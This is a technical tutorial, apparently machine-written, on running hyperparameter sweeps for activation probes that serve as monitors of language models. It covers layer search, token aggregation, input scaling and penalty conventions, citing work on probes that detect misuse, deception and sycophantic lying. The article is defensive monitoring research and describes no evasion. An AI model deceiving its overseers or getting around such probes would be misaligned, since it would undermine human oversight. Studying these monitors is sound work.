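# Hyperparameter sweeps for small probes on model activations: choosing a search space and comparing results

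## What an activation probe is and what a sweep has to decide

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model's own answer is deceptive. The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in 2016 for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026). Researchers first used probes to find out which parts of a network hold which information, and more recently have used them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed probes now used to detect misuse of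 the company's Gemini models.

Probes are attractive because they use activations the model already produces, so they add almost no compute. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes need about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors of similar quality.

Training a probe also takes little compute, so a researcher can fit hundreds in an afternoon, each with a different layer or setting. In a hyperparameter sweep, the researcher trains and scores a probe for each of many configurations, then picks one and states how good it is. The best of several hundred scores is likely to be partly due to luck, so how the researcher runs the sweep affects how much anyone should trust its result.

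### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and its length is the model's width. For a text of 500 tokens, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces 16,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) treat these activations as a single block of layers × tokens × width, and probing as the problem of choosing which part of the block to read.

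Most probes read one layer. The tokens still have to shrink to a single result per text, and the rule that does this is the aggregation: take the mean over tokens, for example, or the maximum, or only the last token. Call the resulting vector x. The linear probe is then

score = w·x + b

p = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and adding the offset b gives a score. The sigmoid function σ converts this score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones. This is logistic regression. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form, with a penalty on large weights, to test whether models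 distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Other probes change one part of this design. A difference-of-means probe sets w, without training, to the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative examples. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe puts a small neural network between the activation and the score, so it can detect patterns that no single direction separates. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts towards the total. A reporter is a probe trained with few or no labels to read out what the model represents as true. Contrast-consistent search is one way to train it.

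### What training sets and what the researcher sets

Training finds the linear probe's parameters, which are its 4,096 weights and the offset. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as the layer, the aggregation, or the strength of the penalty on large weights (a form of regularisation). A configuration gives a value to every hyperparameter. The search space is the set of configurations that a sweep may try, including the range of each setting and the spacing between values in that range.

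Seeds are a third kind of input. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and the spread of scores when only the seed changes is the seed variance. Studies differ in which random choices their seeds control. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 different sets of starting weights. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used ten seeds on their two main models to shuffle which texts went into which split of the data. A penalised logistic regression run to convergence reaches the same weights from any starting point, so its result would barely change with the starting weights but would change with the data split.

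### Three sets of data and two scores

The training set is the labelled data used to fit a probe's parameters. Performance on it is a poor measure of how good a probe is. A linear probe on activations of width 4,096 has 4,097 parameters, so with 1,200 training texts it can almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point about its own more extreme case, with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples.

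The researcher therefore needs a validation set, which is labelled data used only to choose a configuration. The test set is labelled data that the researcher uses only after making every choice. Because a sweep picks its winner for having a high validation score, that score tends to overstate the winner's performance (selection bias). People skip the separate test set too often, since the validation set is already "held out" from training.

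*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much choosing the best layer on test data can inflate the reported peak. The paper studies networks for recordings of brain activity, not language models, but its probes work in the same way. When the researchers chose the layer again on validation data, the peak fell by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst of them. In nine of the 36, a middle layer had seemed to match or beat the network's output, but no longer did after this correction.

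The usual score is AUROC, also written AUC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three positive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative texts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive at 0.9 scores above all three negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 each score above two. The positive therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half. A probe that guesses gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

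Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy needs a threshold above which a text counts as positive, and no single threshold suits both a logistic regression and a difference-of-means probe, because only the logistic regression's scores centre on zero.

A deployed monitor does need a threshold, however, and usually one that keeps false alarms rare. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives that score above a threshold set so that only, say, 1% of negatives do. In the toy example, allowing no false alarms puts the threshold just above 0.8, and only one positive in three scores above it.

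So a probe can have a good AUROC but poor recall, even outside toy examples. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, while the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. A researcher who intends to deploy a probe at a low false positive rate has good reason to check recall at that rate before choosing a configuration.

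### A running example and its cost

This example uses a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the shape of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and 2,000 labelled texts of about 500 tokens each. The training set has 1,200 texts, and the validation and test sets have 400 each. Half of the texts in each set are positive. All figures for this example are calculations or stated assumptions.

At 2 bytes a number, one aggregated vector per text per layer takes

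2,000 texts × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 GB.

That fits in a laptop's memory. Three aggregations take three times as much, about 1.6 GB. Keeping every token multiplies the first figure by 500, to about 262 GB, which is too much for a laptop's memory. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how language models handle physics questions, estimated that storing everything it might need from its two main models would take up to 1.57 TB, and extracted activations in stages instead.

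Aggregating activations before saving them reduces storage but discards information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) acknowledges this loss but describes compression as the only feasible option. An attention probe, for example, needs the individual tokens because it learns how to weight them. Saving fewer layers also reduces storage, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) keeps several evenly spaced ones. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk when a probe reads a single layer. They add that for probes that read many layers, storage and loading time grow with the number of layers, which they think explains why another team preferred to regenerate activations during training.

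What does saving activations buy? *Confidence Without Cause* recorded 0.403 seconds for one pass of a text through Llama-3.1-8B at its own prompt lengths. At that speed 2,000 texts take a little over 13 minutes, and a single pass yields every layer at once. Now consider one plausible sweep:

32 layers × 3 aggregations × 11 penalty strengths = 1,056 fits.

Running all the texts through the model again for every fit would take almost ten days. With the vectors saved on disk, and assuming two seconds a fit, the whole sweep takes about 35 minutes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses this approach, extracting the activations once and then fitting all the probes offline from the saved arrays. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations for each dataset, and note that a search on that scale would be prohibitive when fine-tuning a guard model with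 billions of parameters.

Fitting probes takes little compute, but labels are usually harder to get. The example sweep compares all 1,056 configurations on the same 400 validation texts, and a longer sweep would add configurations without adding texts. If the criterion is recall at a 1% false positive rate, the comparison is less reliable than 400 texts would suggest. Only 200 of them are negatives, so two may pass, and the threshold depends entirely on the score of the third-highest negative.

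Many real projects have far less than this. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, fits a linear probe at every layer and uses a validation set to choose among the layers. It estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling the validation data 10,000 times. In one case, 3,491 of the resamples contained only one class, so the metric could not be computed on them, and fitting more probes would not have helped. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who study training with as few as one to ten positive examples, fixed their hyperparameters in advance and used no validation set for their main results, because someone with so few positives cannot spare any for validation.

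### What the sweep is for

The 1,056 fits produce a table with one row per fit. How to use the table depends on what the researcher wanted to learn, and three goals are common.

Someone who wants the best detector needs only one row of the sweep's results. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, swept over layers, four aggregations and three penalty strengths to find a probe that detects vulnerable code. He chose by cross-validation, which here split the training data into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best choice was layer 17 with the maximum over tokens. Its AUROC was 0.846 in cross-validation and 0.787 on 152 held-out functions from other software projects. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUROC was 0.841 in cross-validation and 0.846 on the held-out functions.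 The held-out score can evidently be lower or higher than the cross-validation score in a single case, and with 152 functions some of the difference will be noise, but in both cases the held-out score is the one that measures the detector's performance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also narrows many rows to a few. Its six datasets and 80 layers gave 480 probes, and the best probe for each dataset was tested further.

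Someone who wants to know where in the model information is represented needs to see how probe accuracy changes across layers, because the best layer alone leaves out most of the answer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether it would answer a question or deflect it (mostly by asking for clarification). Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The peak was 0.866, but it hardly matters which layer reached it, since half the layers did about as well.

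*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) summarizes such a curve with a few numbers, including the first layer to reach 60% accuracy, the peak layer, and the share of layers at 60% or above. It also wisely trains every probe in the same way. In the running example, each layer has 33 fits, and a curve made from the best fit at each layer mixes differences between layers with differences in how well each layer's aggregation and penalty happened to suit the validation texts. Holding the aggregation fixed makes the curve easier to read.

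Even a clean curve needs a baseline. In the same Llama study, a probe trained on the activations of a much smaller model, which had never produced the responses, still reached 0.72 because some prompts were more ambiguous than others. Only the large model's margin above 0.72 might reflect something specific to that model.

The third purpose is to compare types of probe, which requires the best result of each type and some measure of spread. For example, Meyoyan and Del Corro compared probes on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity. Plain pooling scored 73.5 on F1 (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100), a light attention mechanism scored 80.5 and a heavier one scored 84.5, with spreads of about one point or less. The gaps of four to seven points are hard to attribute to chance.

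When scores are close, which method comes out ahead depends on how many fits each one gets. In the running example, each of the three aggregations gets 352 fits, so the comparison among them is even. A difference-of-means probe added to the sweep would have no penalty to tune, so it would get only 32 × 3 = 96 fits, while the logistic regression gets 1,056. The logistic regression would then have eleven times as many chances at a lucky validation score. If it came out ahead, we couldn't tell from the two top validation scores alone whether it was the better probe.

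## Choosing the layer, the token positions and the input scaling

The layer, the token positions and the input scaling determine which numbers a probe receives, so it makes sense to consider them first. If the chosen layer lacks the information, or the aggregation averages it away, no penalty strength will recover it. Scaling changes how strongly the penalty acts, and it can make one layer look better than another only because their activations differ in scale.

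### Searching over layers

In most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. For one token,

vector after layer 13 = vector after layer 12 + what layer 13 adds.

Neighbouring layers share most of their content, and probe scores usually change gradually with depth, so a researcher can search coarsely first and then finely. In the running example, they could try every fourth layer from 4 to 32, then the three layers on either side of the best one. This tests 14 layers instead of 32, which takes 462 fits instead of 1,056.

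At two seconds a fit, a coarse search saves about 20 minutes, which is hardly worth the risk of missing something. It is more useful when storage is the constraint. With every token kept, eight layers need 66 GB instead of 262 GB. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, study whether language models represent truth in one way or several. They saved activations from every layer of their smaller models, every second layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, and every fifth layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

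A coarse grid should still cover the full depth. Ying and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between ordinary true-or-false statements and sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In most of their models, performance peaked in the middle layers and again in the late layers. A search that started in the middle and moved only to layers with better performance would miss the late peak.

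The best depth also depends on what the probe has to detect. In one 32-layer Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes situations. Even for the same task, a relative depth copied from an earlier paper may not suit a new setup. For high-stakes situations, McKenzie and colleagues had chosen layer 31 of 80, which is 39% of the way through their model, while layer 20 of 32 is 62.5% of the way through. Both teams drew on the same training data, but they differed in model size, selection score and treatment of template tokens, so it's hard to know which of these differences changed the choice of layer. Copying seems safer between closely related models. For every pair of base and chat models that Ying and colleagues tuned, the best layer was the same.

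The best layer can also depend on the type of probe. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and MLP probes on 25 language models to predict a word's dictionary form and its grammatical form. Linear probes recovered the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell steadily with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. MLP probes declined much less. For grammatical form, both types of probe stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every depth. So an MLP may do well on a late layer where a linear probe does poorly, and for some properties the choice of layer makes little difference.

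How large does a gap between two layers have to be before it means anything? Suppose layers 16 and 17 score 0.850 and 0.856 on the validation set. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.019, by the usual Hanley–McNeil approximation. Both layers face the same texts, so they share much of that error. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is

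0.019 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.009.

The observed gap of 0.006 is smaller than that, so the two layers are tied for practical purposes.

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio found that every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, and that layers 12 and 13 both reached 1.000. Their rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest score, so they chose layer 12. This is a sensible tie-breaker, since a monitor that reads an earlier layer can produce its score sooner. It would also be reasonable to choose the middle of this plateau, where a small shift in the curve would do the least harm.

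No tie-breaking rule changes the fact that the validation task was too easy to rank ten of the layers, which all scored 0.996 or above. On a harder test, in which models played characters with a reason to lie, the best of five probes at the chosen layer had an AUROC of only 0.706. One of the other nine layers might have done better, but the validation scores were too close to tell. Ying and colleagues used a more demanding criterion. They trained probes on one type of truth, such as facts about the world, tested them on others, such as facts within fiction, and chose the layer by the average AUROC across types. A criterion like this is a better choice for anyone who expects deployment data to differ from the training data.

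### One layer or several joined together

A probe can also read several layers at once, by joining their vectors end to end. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) does this with all the layers of each model to detect requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This removes the need for a layer search and lets the probe combine information that no single layer holds. But every probe in the paper's main comparison reads all the layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers contribute.

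Joining all 32 layers in the running example, each of width 4,096, makes a vector of 131,072 numbers, and the probe has to learn a weight for each from 1,200 texts. A single-layer probe already has more weights than texts, so the joined version depends even more heavily on its penalty. Joining the layers also loses the layer curve, which matters if the goal is to find where in the model the information appears. A smaller experiment is to join three or four well-spaced layers and check whether the validation score beats the best single layer's by more than the noise calculated above. If it doesn't, the single layer is the better choice because it is easier to store, run and explain.

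### What a layer number refers to

Two researchers can both write "layer 12" and mean different layers. For a 32-layer model, the Hugging Face Transformers library returns 33 sets of vectors. Entry 0 is the embedding output (the token vectors before the first layer), and entry 12 is the output of the twelfth layer. But a hook (a small function that captures a component's output) attached to item 12 in the model's list of layers captures the output of the thirteenth layer, because Python counts from zero.

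Neighbouring layers often tie on AUROC, so the score will rarely reveal this mistake, but two quick checks can. First, the output captured by the hook on item 12 should exactly equal entry 13. Second, if every text ends with the same template marker, then in a Llama model the last token's vector at entry 0 (the embedding output) is identical for all texts, and a probe on it must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A higher AUROC means that the code is reading the wrong layer or the wrong token.

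A write-up should also state whether it used vectors from before or after normalisation, because the two differ in scale and carry slightly different information. Before each main step inside a layer, Llama models copy the residual stream, divide each token's vector by the typical size of its entries, and multiply the entries by learned weights. McKenzie and colleagues read the residual stream before normalisation. In the Transformers library, the last hidden state returned for Llama models comes after a final normalisation, while the earlier ones come before one. This difference alone may cause a jump at the right-hand end of a layer curve.

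Besides the residual stream, a probe can read the output of a layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, or its MLP step, which processes each token separately. He and colleagues compared all three on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest of them. On chemical-weapons tests, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 12 points (out of 100) on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma. On biological tests, the winner varied by model. Attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.4 on Gemma, while MLP outputs beat it by 3.6 on Qwen. Repeated runs on the chemical tests had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, so the smaller leads could easily be noise. The leads on the chemical tests are too large to be noise, which suggests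 trying MLP outputs before more layers if there is time to extend the sweep.

### From many tokens to one score

A researcher has to choose which tokens to include before choosing how to combine them. The deception training texts that Bajwa and Poesio used begin with an instruction that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. A probe could get the label from those words alone, so they kept only the assistant's reply. For high-stakes situations, they removed the chat template's markers, which are identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training text. Including the markers in an average would have diluted the signal by about half.

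Let a_t be the activation at token t, n the number of tokens, and z_t = w·a_t the probe's score for that token, leaving out the constant offset. The table gives the common ways to aggregate the n token scores into one, following the definitions in McKenzie and colleagues.

| Aggregation | Score for the text | Signal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z_1 + … + z_n) / n | Evidence spread through the whole text |
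| Maximum | the largest z_t | One decisive word or phrase |
| Last token | z_n | A property settled by the end, such as a final answer |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of k neighbouring scores | A decisive passage of about k tokens |
| Softmax | Σ α_t z_t, where α_t is proportional to exp(z_t / φ) | Mostly strong tokens, with some context |
| Attention | Σ α_t z_t, where α_t is proportional to exp(q·a_t) | Evidence in places the probe must learn to find |

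The weights α_t add up to 1 in the last two rows. The temperature φ controls how strongly softmax favours high scores. A very large φ gives the mean, and a φ close to zero gives the maximum. Attention computes its weights from q instead of w, so a token can receive a large weight even if its own score is low. McKenzie and colleagues used a φ of 5 and a rolling window of 40 tokens.

The method of combining token scores can change which of two texts scores higher. Suppose text A has six tokens with scores 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, and text B has six tokens that all score 1. The mean gives both texts 1. The maximum gives A 6 and B 1, the highest rolling mean over three tokens gives them 2 and 1, and softmax with φ = 5 gives them 2.4 and 1. The last token gives A 0 and B 1, which reverses the order. The maximum's high score for A is correct if A is a dangerous request hidden in an ordinary message, but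 it is a false alarm if A is a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

A single high score raises the mean less in a longer text. In a text of 500 tokens, one score of 6 among zeros raises it by only 0.012. The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer text has more chances to produce a stray high score. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 500 tokens triggers a false alarm about 5% of the time, and one of 3,000 tokens about 26% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but false alarms still become more likely with length, so a threshold set on short texts will be too low for long ones.

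The aggregations also need different amounts of storage. The average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so a mean probe needs only one saved vector per text. The maximum in the table requires saving every token's activation, because the highest-scoring token depends on w, which changes during training. Some people instead save a single vector made of the largest value in each of the 4,096 dimensions. The running example does this, since it stores one vector per text for each aggregation. The resulting vector mixes values from different tokens and usually matches none of them. It can work well, but it is a different probe and should have a different name in the write-up.

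The best aggregation depends on the data, and most disagreements between published comparisons can be explained. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations, while the last token did consistently poorly. Their explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best methods on one medical dataset, perhaps because particular words in it reveal the answer.

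Bajwa and Poesio saw the same pattern for high-stakes conversations from a new source, where a logistic regression on the mean had an AUROC of 0.774 and one on the last token had 0.686. The order reversed for sycophancy, where a difference-of-means probe tested on held-out arithmetic questions scored 0.879 on the last token and 0.802 on the mean. The replies in that dataset follow a template. The sycophantic and honest versions differ only near the end, where the assistant either repeats the user's wrong answer or corrects it, so averaging mixes one informative word with a dozen uninformative ones.

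EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found a similar reversal between two families of datasets, using two small Gemma models. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on the first family, which includes news topics, customer intents and jailbreak prompts, but generally did worse on the second, called Neurons-In-A-Haystack. A sweep that tries only one of the two may miss the better probe for its dataset, and fitting the other takes almost no compute.

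An attention probe can imitate either a mean probe or a last-token probe, but training will not necessarily find the right weights. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is a mean. EleutherAI also added a learned preference for position, which in the limit puts all the weight on the last token. Its attention probe with eight heads, meaning eight separate sets of token weights, mostly beat the mean probes on the first family of datasets. With one head the results were mixed, and the comparison also depended on the optimiser. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, even the eight-head probe was not clearly better than the last-token probe. The amount of data may matter here, because McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and softmax probes needed a minimum number of examples to do well and that the mean probe was strongest on small training sets.

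He et al. worked on long conversations, about 3,000 tokens on average, where legitimate scientists use the same vocabulary as people seeking weapons. They averaged scores over 16-token windows, then took the mean of the eight highest, so that one alarming word could not decide the result. On in-house biology conversations with Llama, this scored 68.3 on their low-false-alarm measure, against 53.5 for softmax. But on six general high-stakes datasets, four different aggregations each came first at least once, even though the model and training data stayed the same. Some of these leads were too small to justify a preference, such as the mean's 98.4 to attention's 98.2 on a set of 86 medical dialogues.

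For 1,200 training texts, a reasonable first sweep includes the mean, the last token and one aggregation that responds to peaks, plus attention if the token-level activations fit on disk.

### Searching in stages

For probes that need individual tokens, trying every layer with every aggregation, probe type and penalty soon takes a lot of compute. Most researchers therefore fix some choices, search over the others, and then revisit the fixed ones. Three published cases illustrate this.

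Ying and colleagues first scored every fifth layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, using logistic regression on activations averaged over tokens, with a fixed penalty. On the five best layers, they compared probe types (logistic regression, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis), ways of using the tokens, and whether to scale the inputs. Logistic regression on averaged activations worked best. They then tried six penalty strengths and chose layer 33 with a penalty 10,000 times weaker than the one they started with.

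Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using the training-free difference-of-means probe, with 5-fold cross-validation on the training data at all 32 layers. They also plotted the logistic-regression curve, but only as a check. They later compared both probe types at the chosen layer, and they acknowledge that this gives the difference of means a mild advantage.

McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 throughout. In a later cross-validation plot, made with a mean probe, accuracy peaked at layer 30, but they kept layer 31 because they had chosen it in an earlier experiment with an early probe design. This probably did not harm their final probe, since accuracy fell only slowly after the peak. It is less clear whether layer 31 was fair to the other aggregations. A last-token probe might have done better at a different layer, which can't be seen when every probe is compared at layer 31.

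The main risk of staging is that it assumes the best layer is the same for every aggregation, which may not hold. Suppose the true validation scores in the running example were as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Layer 20 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

A staged search that starts with the mean picks layer 12, compares aggregations at that layer, keeps the mean, and reports 0.86. It never tests the combination that scores 0.90. A plausible explanation for such a table is that the last token gathers information from earlier tokens as it passes through the layers, so it may hold a summary of the text only in later layers. The mean can pick up the same information earlier, where it first appears.

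Such interactions occur in real results. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean aggregation and 0.571 with the last token on the two unfamiliar datasets combined. The difference of means scored 0.679 and 0.696 respectively, a gap well within the uncertainty. Someone who compared aggregations using only the difference of means would have had no reason to prefer the mean, and might then have used the last token with logistic regression, where it performed much worse.

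Keeping several layers after the first stage, as Ying and colleagues did, is good protection against missing the best combination of layer and aggregation. In the invented table, a search that kept both layers would have found the 0.90. Rerunning the layer search at the end with the final probe is even simpler, and in the running example it takes 32 fits and about a minute. If the best layer stays the same, or moves within a plateau, searching in stages did no detectable harm. If another layer is ahead by more than the noise, the researcher should compare the aggregations again at that layer, and repeat the process until the choice stops changing.

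The rerun can miss a better combination. In the invented table, a layer search with the mean would select layer 12 again. A second short search with the runner-up aggregation takes another minute and would find the better combination. All of these searches use validation data, and the extra fits count as part of the sweep.

### Centring, standardising and the penalty

Centring subtracts the average value from each of the 4,096 inputs. Standardising also divides each input by its standard deviation, so that they all vary by a similar amount. Bajwa and Poesio standardise their activations before fitting logistic regression.

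The averages and standard deviations used for scaling should come from the 1,200 training texts alone and then be applied unchanged to the validation and test texts. Computing them on all 2,000 texts leaks information about the test set into the probe. The effect is often small because no labels are involved, but there is no reason to accept it. With cross-validation, each fold needs its own averages and standard deviations, which a scikit-learn pipeline (an object that joins the scaler and the classifier) recomputes automatically.

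Scaling matters because a penalty acts on the size of the weights, and the size of the weights depends on the size of the inputs. The Python library scikit-learn fits logistic regression by minimising

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses on the training texts),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and a larger C means a weaker penalty. Now multiply every activation by s. The weights w/s give exactly the same scores as before, because (w/s)·(s x) = w·x, and so the losses stay the same. The penalty falls to ½‖w‖²/s². With a new setting C′, the quantity to minimise becomes

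½‖w‖²/s² + C′ × (sum of losses) = (1/s²) × [½‖w‖² + s²C′ × (sum of losses)].

The factor 1/s² in front has no effect on where the minimum lies. The bracket matches the original problem when s²C′ = C, so the same solution requires

C′ = C / s².

If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, the same C gives its probe a penalty 100 times weaker, so an equivalent fit needs a C 100 times smaller.

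This matters for any search across layers, because the residual stream usually grows with depth as each layer adds to it. Using the same C everywhere therefore penalizes early layers more strongly than late ones, and the resulting curve partly reflects that difference. Ying and colleagues held the penalty fixed in their first stage, so if the inputs were unscaled, this somewhat distorted their ranking of layers. Tuning C separately at each layer avoids the problem, provided the range is wide enough to include the best value for every layer.

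The same rule applies when the aggregation method changes. Averages over 500 tokens vary less from text to text than single tokens do. If their standard deviation is a fifth as large, then s = 0.2, and at the same C the penalty is 25 times stronger for the mean probe than for the last-token probe. Concatenating layers creates the same problem within a single probe, because layers with larger activations get a weaker penalty than the rest.

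Dividing every activation at a layer by one number, such as their typical size, puts layers on a common scale. Standardising also puts the individual inputs on a common scale. Without it, an input with a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty 100 times stronger than an input with a standard deviation of 1, for the same effect on the score. In some models, Li and Subramani found middle layers where one or two directions account for nearly all the variance. Ying and colleagues found true and false statements mixed together along the directions of greatest variance in their data, which implies that the useful signal lay in directions with less variance. A penalty on unscaled inputs makes that kind of signal harder for a probe to use.

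Standardising has drawbacks too. It magnifies inputs that barely vary and may be mostly noise, and it treats each input separately, although the directions that matter usually combine many inputs. Neither option is always better, so it's worth including both in the sweep, as Ying and colleagues did.

For a difference-of-means probe, multiplying all the inputs by the same number leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Standardising can change the order, because it divides each input's weight on the original activations by that input's variance. Two papers that both report a difference of means can therefore be using different probes if only one of them standardises.

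Centring alone matters less, because a free offset in logistic regression absorbs the shift and leaves the weights unchanged. Without an offset, as in Bajwa and Poesio's probes, centring affects the weights. Either way, the averages and standard deviations are part of the finished probe. A separate file can hold them, or they can be folded into the probe so that it runs directly on raw activations. Folding them in means dividing each weight by its input's standard deviation, then subtracting from the offset the sum of each new weight times its input's average.

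## Setting ranges for regularisation, learning rate and training length

Once the inputs to a logistic-regression probe are fixed, the only other setting that matters much is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Attention and MLP probes have more settings because researchers train them in many small steps, each adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the number of steps sets the length of training. Papers publish values for all of these settings, but the same penalty value can make the penalty thousands of times stronger or weaker in someone else's code.

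### Two ways to write the penalty

The logistic loss on text i is

ℓ_i = −y_i log p_i − (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i),

where y_i is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and p_i is the probability the probe gives to "positive". A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 whatever the label. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. As the previous section described, scikit-learn adds up the losses and minimises

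½‖w‖² + C × Σ ℓ_i.

Code written in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, more often averages the losses over the n texts and puts a coefficient on the penalty:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ_i + (λ/2) × ‖w‖².

Dividing the first expression by Cn leaves its minimum in the same place and gives

(1/n) × Σ ℓ_i + (1/(2Cn)) × ‖w‖².

The two conventions therefore agree when

λ = 1/(Cn).

In the running example, which has 1,200 training texts, C = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.00083. Increasing C decreases λ, which weakens the penalty.

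Some people leave out the ½, which makes λ equal to 1/(2Cn), but a factor of two rarely matters. Others put λ in front of the penalty but keep the summed loss, which makes λ equal to 1/C, a factor of n away from the averaged version. Bajwa and Poesio give λ = 10 for their logistic regressions. Their sycophancy probes had 2,736 training texts, so λ = 10 means C = 0.1 if they summed the loss and C ≈ 0.000037 if they averaged it. The solver they name is also a scikit-learn option, so C = 0.1 is more likely. If so, using λ = 10 in code that averages the loss would make the penalty 2,736 times stronger than theirs.

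### The same C at different data sizes

Because λ = 1/(Cn), a fixed C gives a weaker penalty relative to the average loss as the number of texts, n, grows. At C = 1, λ is 0.1 for 10 texts, 0.00083 for 1,200 and 0.00001 for 100,000.

Minimising scikit-learn's expression is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any labels, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance C. If C is fixed, this assumption has less influence as the amount of data grows, whereas a fixed λ keeps the penalty in proportion to the data. Either behaviour can be reasonable, but readers need both C and n to work out how strong the penalty was relative to the data.

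The n in these formulas is the number of rows of data, which may not be the number of texts. In the running example, training on individual tokens, each with the label of its text, gives 600,000 rows. C = 1 then gives a λ of about 0.0000017, 500 times smaller than with one row per text.

This can also confound an experiment. For their main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept C at 1 and compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam detection). With five positives, n is 10 in the balanced set and 1,755 in the other. They weighted the two classes equally, but scikit-learn's class weights still add up to n, so the penalty was about 175 times weaker relative to the loss in the larger set. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC on spam by 0.045 on average across their five best probes. For any of those probes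 that were logistic regressions, some of the gain could have come from the weaker penalty. Tyagi and Heimersheim also ran a version in which cross-validation chose C, which is a better test of what the negatives contributed.

Small changes in the number of training texts don't matter. Five-fold cross-validation on 1,200 texts fits each probe to 960 of them, which makes the penalty 25% stronger than in the final fit on all 1,200. That is far less than the gap between neighbouring values in a normal sweep. But a researcher who tunes C on a pilot set of 200 texts and then trains on 20,000 should tune it again.

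### Ranges that other researchers have used

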